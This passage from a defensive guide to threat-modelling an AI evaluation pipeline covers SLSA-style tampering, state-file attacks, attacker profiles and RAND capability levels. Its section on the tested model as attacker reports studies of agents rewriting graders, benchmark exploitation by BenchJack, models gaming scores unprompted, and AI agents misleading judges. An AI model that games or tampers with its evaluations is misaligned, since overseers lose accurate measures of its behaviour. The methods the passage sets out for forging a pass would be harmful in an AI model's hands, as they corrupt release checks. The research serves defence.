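In SLSA's example, a package ecosystem keeps a configuration file that lists where each package should come from. A package's producers can edit its entry. The entry for MyPackage lists one approved source repository, good/my-package. The attacker adds a second, evil/my-package, builds a malicious version from it and uploads the result. The verifier accepts the package because it matches the recorded expectations. SLSA's remedy is to require authorisation, such as review by two people, for changes to those expectations. The working draft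 keeps the same wording.

The hypothetical pipeline has every element of this example. The gate is the verifier, and its expectations are the threshold, the prompt and the suppression list. The chatbot's engineers can edit these, as SLSA's package producers can edit the entry that governs their package. Adding evil/my-package to a list of accepted sources is much like adding an entry to a suppression list, since both widen what the check lets through and leave the existing entries intact.

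The evaluation pipeline is harder to protect because some of its settings are matters of judgement, such as whether the right limit is 1% or 1.5%, or whether a certain finding is a false alarm. A source repository is either the official one or not, and a reviewer would probably question an unfamiliar name, but a second reviewer who doesn't know the reasons for an old setting can easily approve a new one. Two-person review therefore works better if the file records why each setting has its value and what evidence would justify changing it.

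Another SLSA entry describes how a change can escape review. A producer requires two people to approve every change except those to documentation, defined as any file ending in .md. An attacker names a harmful program help.md, and the exception lets it through. SLSA recommends removing such exceptions. Evaluation teams have more reason than most to follow this advice, because a judge's prompt is ordinary prose and is often stored in a text file. Under a rule like this one, an engineer could rewrite the prompt's definition of a violation without disguising the file or getting anyone's approval.

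### Edits to the state file

The state file in the invented example holds a position marker, a baseline and a list of findings already reported. Many pipelines also keep the last verdict for other systems to look up. An attacker can use each of these four items.

**The position marker.** The marker records where the last run ended, and each run samples the conversations that came in after it. If someone moves the marker past most of the day's conversations, no run ever grades the skipped conversations. If a twentieth of the day's traffic remains, the sample shrinks to about 100, and the bad chatbot passes on 28% of nights, as it did after the cut in the sampling rate. If nothing remains, the pipeline finds no violations because it has no conversations to grade, and a carelessly written gate would report a pass.

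Moving the marker backwards can work even better. Suppose the chatbot broke its rules in 0.5% of conversations until yesterday and in 2.5% today. Setting the marker back nine days makes the run cover nine good days and one bad one, for an average rate of 0.7%. With ten times the usual sample, the measured rate will almost certainly not exceed 1%. But the judge's bill for that night would also be ten times as high, which someone might notice.

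Suppose the **baseline** is 0.8% and the pipeline raises an alarm when the night's rate is more than 1.5 times the baseline. If an attacker overwrites the baseline with 2.5%, a jump to that rate no longer triggers the alarm. The baseline can also rise gradually without an attacker if each run saves its own result as the new baseline. A rate that rises by 40% per run goes from 0.8% to 1.1%, 1.6%, 2.2% and 3.1%, nearly quadrupling without any single step being large enough to trigger the alarm.

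In the invented pipeline, the fixed limit of 1% would still block the release, because the gate doesn't use the baseline. Other teams block a release only if it is clearly worse than the previous one. Their threshold is the baseline, which an unreviewed program rewrites after every run.

An attacker can add a fault that nobody has reported to the **list of findings already reported**. The pipeline then treats the fault as known when it first appears and raises no alarm. In the invented pipeline the fault still counts towards the limit, because reported findings are counted. In a pipeline that counts only new findings, the entry has the same effect as a suppression, but an engineer who checked the suppression list would not find it. Marking the refund promises as reported, for example, would remove 35 of the 50 violations from the count.

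A release system may fetch the latest cached verdict instead of waiting for a new one. If the current run crashes, the latest verdict is an old one, perhaps a pass for a version of the chatbot that is no longer in use. An attacker can exploit this by making the run fail, without forging anything. The cached verdict was correct for the version it was issued for, but applying it to another version violates QA integrity. Each verdict should therefore include the version tested and the time of the run, and the release system should reject a verdict that doesn't match the release.

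### Why teams overlook state

The marker in a state file affects the next run just as the threshold in a configuration file does. But people think of the state file as a by-product, and since nobody chose which conversation the marker points to, nobody feels responsible for it. W3C avoids this oversight in its diagrams by counting anything that retains information as a data store, from a configuration table to a temporary cache. A team that follows this convention has to include the state file in its diagram and then ask who can write to it.

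A program writes the state file, and many review rules are looser for changes made by programs. SLSA describes a file that a robot account generates and may submit without review, so an attacker who takes over the robot can submit anything. The specification calls for two people to review such changes, without counting the robot's approval. That is reasonable for a file that changes once a month, but if it changed every night, the reviewers would soon be approving numbers they couldn't judge.

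State usually sits outside the code repository too, because hundreds of automatic updates would clutter the history. As a result, there is no record of who changed what, and no review of the changes. Each run also overwrites the file. If somebody moves the marker forward on Tuesday, that night's run replaces the value with a new, normal one, and the file no longer contains any trace of the gap. A raised threshold, by comparison, stays in the configuration until someone changes it back, and the repository keeps both edits.

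So state needs protection that doesn't depend on a person reading every change. The team can allow only the pipeline's own job to write to the storage and give administrators access only on request. It can also keep every old version, so that investigators can find Tuesday's gap later. The program can refuse values that make no sense, such as a marker later than the newest conversation or a baseline above the limit, and these checks belong in the reviewed code. None of these measures stops an attacker who controls the job itself. The pipeline would pass that attacker's values on to later, uncompromised runs, much as a poisoned build cache does in ordinary software.

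Some state doesn't need to be stored. The invented pipeline doesn't need a marker, because the program could use the date to find and grade the previous calendar day's conversations. It could also recalculate the baseline from saved results. Each value the program no longer stores is one fewer item in the inventory, although the saved results would then need protection.

### Writing exclusions

A team should record in its threat model where it stopped tracing the components that a verdict depends on, because that chain has no natural end. The runner depends on an operating system, which depends on a processor, which came from a factory. W3C uses a similar example, in which a threat model for a web styling standard gains little from noting that someone could have tampered with a phone's chips during manufacture.

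An exclusion needs four pieces of information: what the team leaves out, why, who accepted the risk, and what would bring it back in. For the invented pipeline, three exclusions might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | Accepted by | What would bring it back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks inside the judge provider's systems | The company can neither inspect nor change those systems | Head of security | The provider reports a breach, or the company starts running its own judge |
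| Physical access to the runner | The CI/CD platform supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run | Head of security | The team moves the job to its own machines |
| Theft of a prepared test set | The pipeline grades only live conversations | Head of security | The team adds prepared tests |

The wording of the first column matters most. The entry for the judge should cover only what happens inside the model provider's systems, since that is the only part the company can't control. "The judge" would be far too broad, because the company chooses the model, writes the prompt and holds the key. Apache Magpie, an open-source project that uses language models to help maintainers deal with vulnerabilities, makes the same distinction. It treats the model provider's infrastructure as a trusted component with its own threat model. It also assigns defects in the sandbox it uses to the sandbox's vendor,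 so readers know who is responsible for them.

A threat model that leaves out a provider's systems can still cover how the team uses the provider. FedRAMP requires cloud companies to document how they use and configure each relevant third-party resource, why they use it, and which measures reduce the possible harm. For the judge, such a note could record the exact model version and the fact that an employee reads 50 randomly chosen conversations each week. That employee might be the first to notice if a problem inside the provider's systems affected the judge. A similar note helps with settings that a team inherits from a third party's template.

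A reason for excluding someone from one threat model may not apply to another. Apache Groovy's *Threat Model* treats whoever operates the build and CI system as fully trusted. That makes sense for a programming language, which can hardly defend a program against the person who compiles it. In the invented pipeline, however, the operator of the CI/CD platform can pause the scheduler, read the secrets and alter the state file. An evaluation team that copied Groovy's assumption would exclude one of the people best placed to produce a false pass.

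A supplier's exclusions can also become its customer's responsibility. Promptfoo doesn't count hostile content passing through its evaluation process as designed as a vulnerability, for example when a model's output ends up in a grading prompt. It also doesn't accept reports of problems that arise only when users run untrusted configurations or datasets with their own privileges. It does accept reports of cases where its software executes such data as code without the user having configured it to. These limits are sensible for a toolmaker, but every conversation that the invented pipeline grades puts the chatbot's output and a customer's words into a grading prompt. If the company used Promptfoo, its own threat model would have to cover hostile content in those prompts.

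SLSA is a good example of how to be open about such limits. Its threat list includes threats that the specification doesn't currently address, such as two trusted people colluding to write and approve a bad change, and the whole group of availability threats. So a team that met every SLSA requirement would still have to decide for itself what happens when a run ends without a verdict.

An exclusion can become permanent if nobody looks at it again. The card industry's rules require companies to confirm their scope at least once a year and document how they determined it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, version 4.0 of those rules also requires a justification for every environment that a company leaves out. For an evaluation pipeline, a yearly review would be too slow as the only safeguard. If the team moved the job to its own machines in March, the exclusion for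 physical access would immediately be wrong, but the team might not discover this until a review in December. The last column of the table deals with this problem, provided that the people who make such changes know about it. The simplest way to ensure that they do is to keep the threat model in the same repository as the workflow file and have whoever reviews a workflow change also check the exclusions.

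The person who accepts a risk should not gain from a pass, so the table lists the head of security for every risk. The release manager knows the pipeline better and would probably answer faster, but someone with a launch date to meet has a reason to judge the remaining risk small.

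## Who the attackers are, and whether the tested model is one

The inventory shows who could change each part of the pipeline, but not who would want to, or how an outsider would get that far. A team records this in attacker profiles. Six fields are usually enough:

- goal: what the attacker wants, such as a pass for one particular release;
- starting access: what the attacker can already read, change or run;
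- skill: what the attacker knows about security and about this pipeline;
- resources: the people, money and equipment available;
- patience: how long the attacker can wait or keep trying;
- cost of being caught: what the attacker stands to lose.

A field is worth filling in only if the answer could change a defence. A log of everyone who edits the configuration deters an engineer with a job to lose, but not an anonymous stranger. A token that expires after an hour stops an intruder who needs a day to understand the pipeline, but not the engineer, who can log in again.

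### Three attackers of the invented pipeline

Each attacker in this table wants to change the chatbot's verdict. That goal is unusual for the intruder and the package's controller, since the known mass attacks on development pipelines targeted credentials.

| Field | Engineer with write access | Intruder with a stolen CI/CD token | Someone who controls an installed package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a late release out | Sell a pass, or embarrass the company with a bad release | Get passes for one customer of the package |
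| Starting access | Can edit the configuration without review and read past results | Has the nightly job's rights: can read conversations and write the state file | Can run code on the runner each time the job installs the package |
| Skill | Little security skill, full knowledge of the pipeline | Good security skill, no knowledge of the pipeline | Good programming skill, little knowledge of the pipeline |
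| Resources | One person, no budget | One person or a small gang | One person, plus the time to maintain or take over a package |
| Patience | Until the launch date | Days, until the token expires or somebody revokes it | Months, until the company installs the altered version |
| Cost of being caught | The job, perhaps prosecution | The token, and little else if the intruder is anonymous | The package account and any reputation attached to it |

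The engineer has the least money and needs the least security skill, but is probably the most dangerous of the three. Anyone who has read the nightly results knows that a suppression entry for refund promises would hide 35 of the bad chatbot's 50 violations. The intruder can move the marker in the state file, but first has to work out what it does. Whoever controls the package could change the count while the job runs, without touching the configuration or state. But many other companies may install the same package, so the altered code would have to detect when it is running in this pipeline.

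### Where the profiles merge

An intruder who steals an engineer's login instead of the job's token can edit the configuration without review, and the repository records each edit under the engineer's name. The intruder still has less to lose than the engineer, who might hesitate over an edit that could end a career. If caught, the intruder loses only a login that somebody would have revoked eventually.

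Other attacker profiles also overlap. A package that copies the job's credential gives a token to whoever controls the package. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an engineer combines an insider's access with a state's patience, which is why Banerjee and Aarne say their insider and state categories overlap. An AI coding agent that works through an engineer's account has that engineer's rights.

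It therefore makes sense to describe each threat by the access the attacker has. "Someone with an engineer's rights adds a suppression entry" covers the dishonest engineer, the thief and the coding agent, and requiring a second person to approve the entry works against all three unless the attacker controls both accounts. The rest of the profile is useful for judging how likely the threat is, and again after an incident. If the log shows an engineer's account, investigators have to establish who was using it before they accuse anybody.

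### Four attackers on the integrity of AI models

Banerjee and Aarne profile the attackers who might secretly alter a frontier AI model, for instance by planting harmful behaviour in its training data. Their profiles have nearly the same fields as the ones above.

| Attacker | Skill | Constraints | Ways in | Cost of being caught | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Very high | Almost no budget limit | Network intrusion, recruited insiders, suppliers, deceived staff | Diplomatic costs, possibly sanctions | Highest of the four |
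| Insiders | High, because of their access and knowledge | What one person can reach and knows how to do | Direct access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution | Moderate |
| Misaligned AI agents | Depends on the model | The environment in which the model runs | Direct access to training systems and data | Retraining, modification or shutdown | Low for now, but may rise soon |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderate | Little money and expertise | Poisoned public datasets | Military retaliation or prosecution | Moderate, with less chance of success than a state |

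The likelihoods are unquantified judgements. States rank first because they have strong motives, ample resources and a record of similar operations, such as the Triton malware that attacked industrial control systems. Insiders' access raises the estimate for them, while the threat of prosecution lowers it. That threat may be weaker than it looks, because as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who sabotage a model through legitimate access. An engineer who raises a threshold is probably more likely to be dismissed than put on trial.

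They also single out executives, who can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence an internal review. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the systems, and their actions attract less attention.

Misaligned agents are models that, during training, developed goals their developers did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to attack a successor's training. Skill at least now looks like a weaker limit, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That break-in is not evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

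Criminals who want money are not on the list because stolen model weights, stolen data and ransomware all pay better, and because altering a model takes more expertise than the proceeds would justify. Banerjee and Aarne considered a scheme in which an attacker biases a model that investment firms consult, then trades ahead of its advice. They rejected it as too uncertain because nobody could predict how much the model would influence actual trades, and because regulators watch for unusual trades.

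Only the first reason carries over to an evaluation pipeline. Poisoning a frontier model is hard, but a criminal who already holds the right login needs almost no expertise to raise a threshold. The criminal still needs a buyer, though. Few people would buy a pass for a support chatbot, but many might buy a place on a public leaderboard, including anyone who has bet on the ranking. The invented company can reasonably rank criminals low among the people who would change a verdict, but the owner of a leaderboard should not.

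### RAND's five levels of attacker

A profile describes one attacker, but a team also needs to specify how strong an attacker its defences should withstand. The most developed scale for AI companies comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024) on preventing the theft of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of "operational capacity".

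| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No access, no equipment in place |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | No access, own hacking tools |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Large attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, access to sensitive systems |
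| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists in several fields | A year | Up to $10 million | State powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. RAND acknowledged that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in many ways, but it wanted to help companies and policymakers match security to the level of danger. It therefore also defined five security levels, each designed to stop attackers at the corresponding level of capacity.

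In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) have since extended the scale to a second kind of secret, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They kept the five levels of attacker, worked with 20 experts to identify 44 ways to steal this knowledge, and set out five new security levels for protecting it. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, configuration mistakes and weaknesses in the software supply chain. Two of the three attackers in the invented company's profiles use such openings, so neither has to be a sophisticated gang.

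Both reports are about confidentiality. *Securing AI Model Weights* sets integrity aside, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it only where it affects confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity, so an evaluation team has to adapt RAND's scale on its own, and several of the scale's assumptions change.

One difference is size, since RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. A changed threshold is only a few bytes long, so no alarm on network traffic will catch it. Know-how is a closer comparison because a colleague can give away a valuable technique in a conversation. But stealing know-how still requires getting information out, whereas altering a verdict requires getting a change in. Limiting who can write to the threshold therefore protects the pipeline far more than limiting who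 can read it.

Insiders also fit the scale less well. RAND put them at level 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. That seems reasonable for the theft of weights, since an employee still has to get a huge file out of the building or the network. But in the invented pipeline, an engineer can produce a false pass in a minute with a text editor. A company that defended only against levels 1 and 2 would therefore leave out one of the easiest attacks it faces. The threat model should list attackers' access separately from their capacity.

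The company's interests also differ between weight theft and a false pass on an evaluation. A developer loses money if somebody steals its weights, so its managers and security team both want to prevent theft. A false pass may benefit the managers, at least until customers complain. RAND's levels measure what an attacker can do, but not whether anyone in the company would prefer the attack to succeed.

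### The case for treating the tested model as an attacker

A team also has to decide whether to count the AI system under test as an attacker. The argument for counting it is that AI agents, which can run commands and edit files, have altered evaluation code or data within their reach. Researchers often call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

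*RewardHackingAgents*, which ran the scripted attacks on grading code, also let agents work without a script. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Their instructions were to improve the score and did not mention tampering. The researchers ran each model 240 times under each of four sets of restrictions. In half of the runs, the agent tried to change how the evaluation computed or reported its result. All of these changes took effect when the agent could edit the evaluation code, and none did when the researchers scored the work with a clean copy stored elsewhere. This protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. No agent read the hidden test data during training.

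The figure of one half is weak evidence of how often a current model would try to tamper with its evaluation. Any edit to the evaluation program counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Each sample also combined two versions of the agent in equal numbers, so the same rate for both models could mean that one version nearly always edited the program and the other never did. And both models are far weaker than those that companies now test. The experiment is still good evidence that tampering can happen without instructions, and that a clean copy of the grader defeats this form of it.

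In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks. They wanted to find out how much a capable attacker could do with a tested agent's access. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles data that the agent controls. Then it searches for eight known classes of flaw, such as a shared environment for agent and grader. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, using only the information and actions available to a tested model.

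Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, it reached a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. They then had another agent repair each benchmark and let BenchJack try again. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but on six benchmarks the new attacks still worked on more than half as many tasks as before. The other four already had better separation between agent and grader. After up to three rounds of repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and in two of them it could not cheat on any. The researchers conclude that patching the code cannot make up for a misplaced trust boundary.

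BenchJack was instructed to cheat, so its success rate measures how often cheating was possible. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs without being told to.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, build their whole threat model around the tested agent. The agent and any code it runs are the adversary, while the host machine, the operating system and the monitoring software count as trusted. BenchShield, their monitoring system, follows a test from set-up to the release of the score and checks seven conditions:

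- the agent cannot see hidden material, such as the answers;
- it cannot control anything that belongs to the grader;
- only declared outputs pass from the agent to the grader;
- the score comes from the grader;
- a crash or a missing result never counts as a pass;
- no protected information leaks through logs or feedback, and nothing left over from one run affects the next;
- an accepted answer means what the test's designers intended.

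Software can check the first six conditions from records of the run, but the last needs judgement. The conditions on crashes and leftovers apply to the invented pipeline, where an old verdict or an altered state file could produce a false pass without any action by the chatbot.

BenchShield classifies each run as clean, as having an open path that the agent did not visibly use, as containing a violation by the agent, or as having too little evidence to decide. It reached a decision on 126 of 144 test runs, and about 96% of those decisions were correct. It classified none of the 60 deliberate attacks as clean, but it wrongly reported a violation by the agent in three honest runs. A detector given only the transcript, without the host machine's records, was right 36% of the time. An evaluation team that wants to know whether a model cheated therefore needs evidence beyond the model's own account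 of its work.

Zheng and colleagues also had people examine 456 public records of agents at work, and 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. This figure doesn't estimate how common reward hacking is, because the collection includes runs in which somebody had prompted the agent to cheat. The typical first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after a stretch of honest work, so an inspection of the starting files would have missed it. Running the grader in a separate environment would have closed 82% to 95% of the openings that concern the first four conditions, but it would not have fixed graders that treat a failure as a pass or tests that reward the wrong thing.

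### The case for a separate threat model

The argument for dealing with the tested model elsewhere is that a profile designed for people fits it badly. The invented chatbot has no login, cannot open the configuration and does not interact with the runner. It can influence the verdict only through the replies that the judge reads. But an agent that solves programming tasks inside its own test environment has far more access, and the experiments above all involve such agents.

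Motives are even harder to identify when the attacker is a model. A model has no bonus or grievance, and prosecution cannot deter it. An agent may change a grader because training rewarded high scores, or because it misunderstood the task, and the altered file can look the same in either case. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) avoids the question by defining tampering without reference to intent. It examines agents that repeatedly rewrite the software around their own model to perform better, and looks for changes that broke a rule, such as one that made the recorded score differ from the real one. In public records of five such systems, the share of rounds with at least one suspect change ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. These rates are approximate because a language model identified the changes, and it had classified about 90% of edits correctly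 in tests with known answers. The agents had permission to rewrite their software, which few tested models have.

The remedies also differ. A company can vet engineers, require a colleague to approve their configuration changes, or dismiss them, whereas it can retrain a model, withdraw it, or redesign the test. Requiring approval for configuration changes doesn't stop a chatbot from misleading the judge with its replies.

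Much of this disagreement disappears once a team considers the vulnerabilities in a pipeline separately from who will exploit them, as BenchShield does. A security team has to know what the model can reach, but it can close an open path to the grader without explaining why a model would take it. The people who study the model's behaviour need that explanation, because a model that tends to cheat will still have that tendency in settings where the path is open.

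A team that counts the tested model as a possible attacker has to list everything the model can read, write or run during a test, and update the list whenever the model gains a tool. It also has to repeat its attack tests after each model upgrade, since the attacker's skill has changed. If a check catches the model tampering, the result is both a security incident and a finding about the model, so the team should decide beforehand who handles it.

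A team that leaves the tested model off its list of attackers has to name the document that does cover the model, and the person responsible. It must also verify that the model cannot reach the configuration, the state or the grader, because the exclusion depends on that. Misleading text is the threat most likely to be missing from both documents, because security staff may treat a reply that fools the judge as a problem with the model's behaviour, while the model's developers treat it as a fault in the judge.

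The decision is best based on what the tested model can reach. If it can run code or write files on any machine that the pipeline trusts, it belongs in the main threat model as an attacker. Otherwise a separate document can cover its motives and training, as long as the main one treats its output as untrusted. The invented chatbot is in the second group, so the team can list its replies with customers' messages as text that might manipulate the judge. The chatbot would move to the first group if the company let it run programs on the company's servers.

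### Choosing and recording a ceiling

No company can defend a nightly test against every attacker, so the threat model needs to specify the strongest attacker the company aims to stop. That choice depends on what a false pass would be worth to attackers at each level of capability and what it would cost to keep them out.

RAND's level 3 is a sensible ceiling for the invented company, because a foreign intelligence agency gains little from a support chatbot that promises too many refunds. Going further is also much harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a company could probably defend its know-how against level 3 without changing its basic structure, but that levels 4 and 5 would transform how people work and might require government help. Those measures protect secrets, so they are only a rough guide to how hard it would be to protect a verdict. A company that supplies models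 to a defence ministry would face a different calculation, since Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers.

A ceiling should exclude capabilities rather than types of attacker. If the threat model excludes "state agencies", a reader may conclude that a token stolen by a state is out of scope, although the defence is the same whoever steals it. RAND likewise defines its levels by resources and treats their names as examples. Of the 38 attack methods it examined, only eight were probably out of reach for levels 1 to 3 but feasible above them, so the other 30 would still need attention with a ceiling at level 3.

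A ceiling also doesn't justify neglecting weak attackers, because they are numerous and RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed about 64% of the time.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues phrase their guidance as a condition: if an organisation wants to protect this asset against an attacker of that level, these are the measures it would probably need. The same form works for recording a ceiling, which otherwise needs the same details as any other exclusion. The invented company's entry might read:

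> We protect the chatbot's verdict against outside attackers up to RAND's level 3, and against anyone with write access to the pipeline, whatever their skill or budget. We exclude methods that only levels 4 and 5 can use, because such attackers would gain too little from a false pass to justify the cost of defending against them. The head of security accepted this risk on 1 December 2026. We will reconsider if we sell the chatbot to a government or a bank, if a supplier reports an attack by a state, or if a method we excluded becomes available to ordinary criminals.

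The last condition may apply sooner than the team expects. Banerjee and Aarne warn that AI tools for finding and exploiting software flaws could give moderately skilled groups abilities that once required a state's resources. The budget and headcount in RAND's table date from 2024, and a small gang with capable AI agents may now do the work of a much larger one. The team should check the ceiling against what attackers can do now, even if nothing about the company has changed.

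## What a malicious insider can change

The invented company has decided to protect its verdict against anyone with write access to the pipeline, so it needs to know what each of those people could do alone. The table covers six roles. As before, the bad chatbot breaks a rule in 2.5% of its conversations and would normally pass on about one night in a million.

| Role | Normal work | What the person could do alone | Nights on which the bad chatbot passes | Trace left |
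|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test author | Sets the threshold, sampling rate and suppression list | Suppress refund promises as a known false alarm | 92% | An edit under the author's name |
| Judge-prompt editor | Defines a violation | Exempt half of the violations | 18% | An edit under the editor's name |
| Pipeline engineer | Maintains the programs and chooses the judge model | Switch to a judge that misses 60% of violations | 56% | An edit under the engineer's name |
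| Repository administrator | Manages accounts and review rules | Turn off code review, make the program always report a pass, turn review back on | 100% | Entries in the platform's audit log |
| Release manager | Reads the verdict and decides on the release | Wait for a lucky night | Still about one in a million | None |
| Executive | Sets launch dates and pay | Order any of the others to act | Depends on the order | Perhaps only a conversation |

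The test author, the prompt editor and the pipeline engineer all have the same write access, so the prompt editor could raise the threshold just as easily as the other two. If the company restricted each person to the settings their job requires, it would gain only limited protection, because a single suppression entry does almost as much damage as a threshold of 3%.

The release manager looks harmless in the table only because the chatbot breaks the rules so often. A chatbot that breaks a rule in 1.25% of conversations is also over the limit, but it passes on about 18% of nights. A manager who can choose which of five nights' verdicts counts has about a 64% chance of finding at least one pass, without changing anything. The company can prevent this by deciding beforehand which run counts, for instance the first complete run on each release candidate.

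### Ordinary edits and unprovable motives

Engineers change configurations often, and a malicious edit comes with the same kind of explanation as an honest one. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a year and one of them is malicious. A reviewer who flags 90% of malicious edits and 5% of honest ones will flag about 11 edits a year. About ten of those will be honest, so a company that treated every flag as an accusation would mostly accuse innocent people.

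Evidence of intent often has to come from outside the system. *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條, describes a criminal case in Beijing in which an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's AI training material and models in September 2024. He said he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors found private messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded from them that he had been clearing space for the acquaintance's model. A log of the deletion alone would have been consistent with either explanation. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the judgment.

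A company can protect its verdicts without determining anyone's motives if every edit has a written reason that a colleague can check. If an engineer suppresses warnings about refund promises as false alarms, the colleague can read ten of the suppressed conversations to see whether the chatbot broke the rule. If it did, the company should remove the suppression, whatever the engineer intended. A false reason is also useful evidence if the company later has to prove intent.

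### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Of the two best-known insider cases at AI companies, one concerned a live chatbot's prompt and the other concerned model training. They are useful for understanding insiders' access and companies' controls, but neither involved an evaluation, so they are not evidence that anyone has falsified a verdict.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI: an employee had made the change without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help. The company reversed it once users complained.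 Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read.

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had got round its existing code review. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which announced three remedies:

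- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change;
- it would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review;
- a team would be on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

These facts come from xAI's own account. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved. The motive for the May change is therefore unknown, and outsiders cannot judge whether the added checks fix the weakness that allowed it.

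Users noticed both changes because Grok's answers are public and, in February, so was its prompt. The public can't see the hypothetical judge's answers or prompt. If somebody edits that prompt, the only visible effect is a lower count of violations, which most readers of the report will welcome. The company could copy xAI's first remedy on a smaller scale by sending every change in the judge's prompt to everyone who relies on the verdict.

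### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had deliberately attacked its AI training systems, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company also demanded a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses.

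The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to an October 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*). ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October.

Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's programs, but almost everything else is in dispute. 钛媒体's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares his version with ByteDance's notices and with a statement that former colleagues published in October 2026.

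| Account | Duration | What it affected | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian | About five times in some ten days | One intern's programs | Retaliation, because that intern was stopping other people's jobs |
| ByteDance | About two months, June and July 2024 | The team's model training | Anger over how the team shared out resources |
| Former colleagues | March to the end of July 2024 | An image project and a large video project | Competition for computing power |

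The former colleagues say that the sabotage looked like random faults and that Tian attended the meetings where the team tried to explain them. On 30 July a team member found altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team put the matter aside for lack of direct evidence. The next day another colleague found many suspicious programs in his directory.

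One allegation relates more directly to evaluation. The former colleagues say that Tian offered them an image model to test on an internal server, and that it was PixArt, a publicly available model, instead of the one his project was supposed to be training. They also say that the set-up altered their requests so that a side-by-side comparison would not expose the swap. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to these claims when 凤凰网科技 published its article. If the claims are true, the testers honestly reported results for the wrong model. A review of the threshold, the prompt and the judge would not have caught the swap, because all three could have been correct.

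### Falsified steel tests at a foundry

The clearest example of an insider who falsified test results and admitted it in court comes from another industry. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken since 2008, cast steel for the hulls of US Navy submarines. The Navy required each casting to meet strength and toughness standards. When castings failed the laboratory's tests, the director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, altered the results.

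Thomas falsified the test results for 32 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, and the castings were destined for 30 submarines. She pleaded guilty to major fraud in November 2021, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines.

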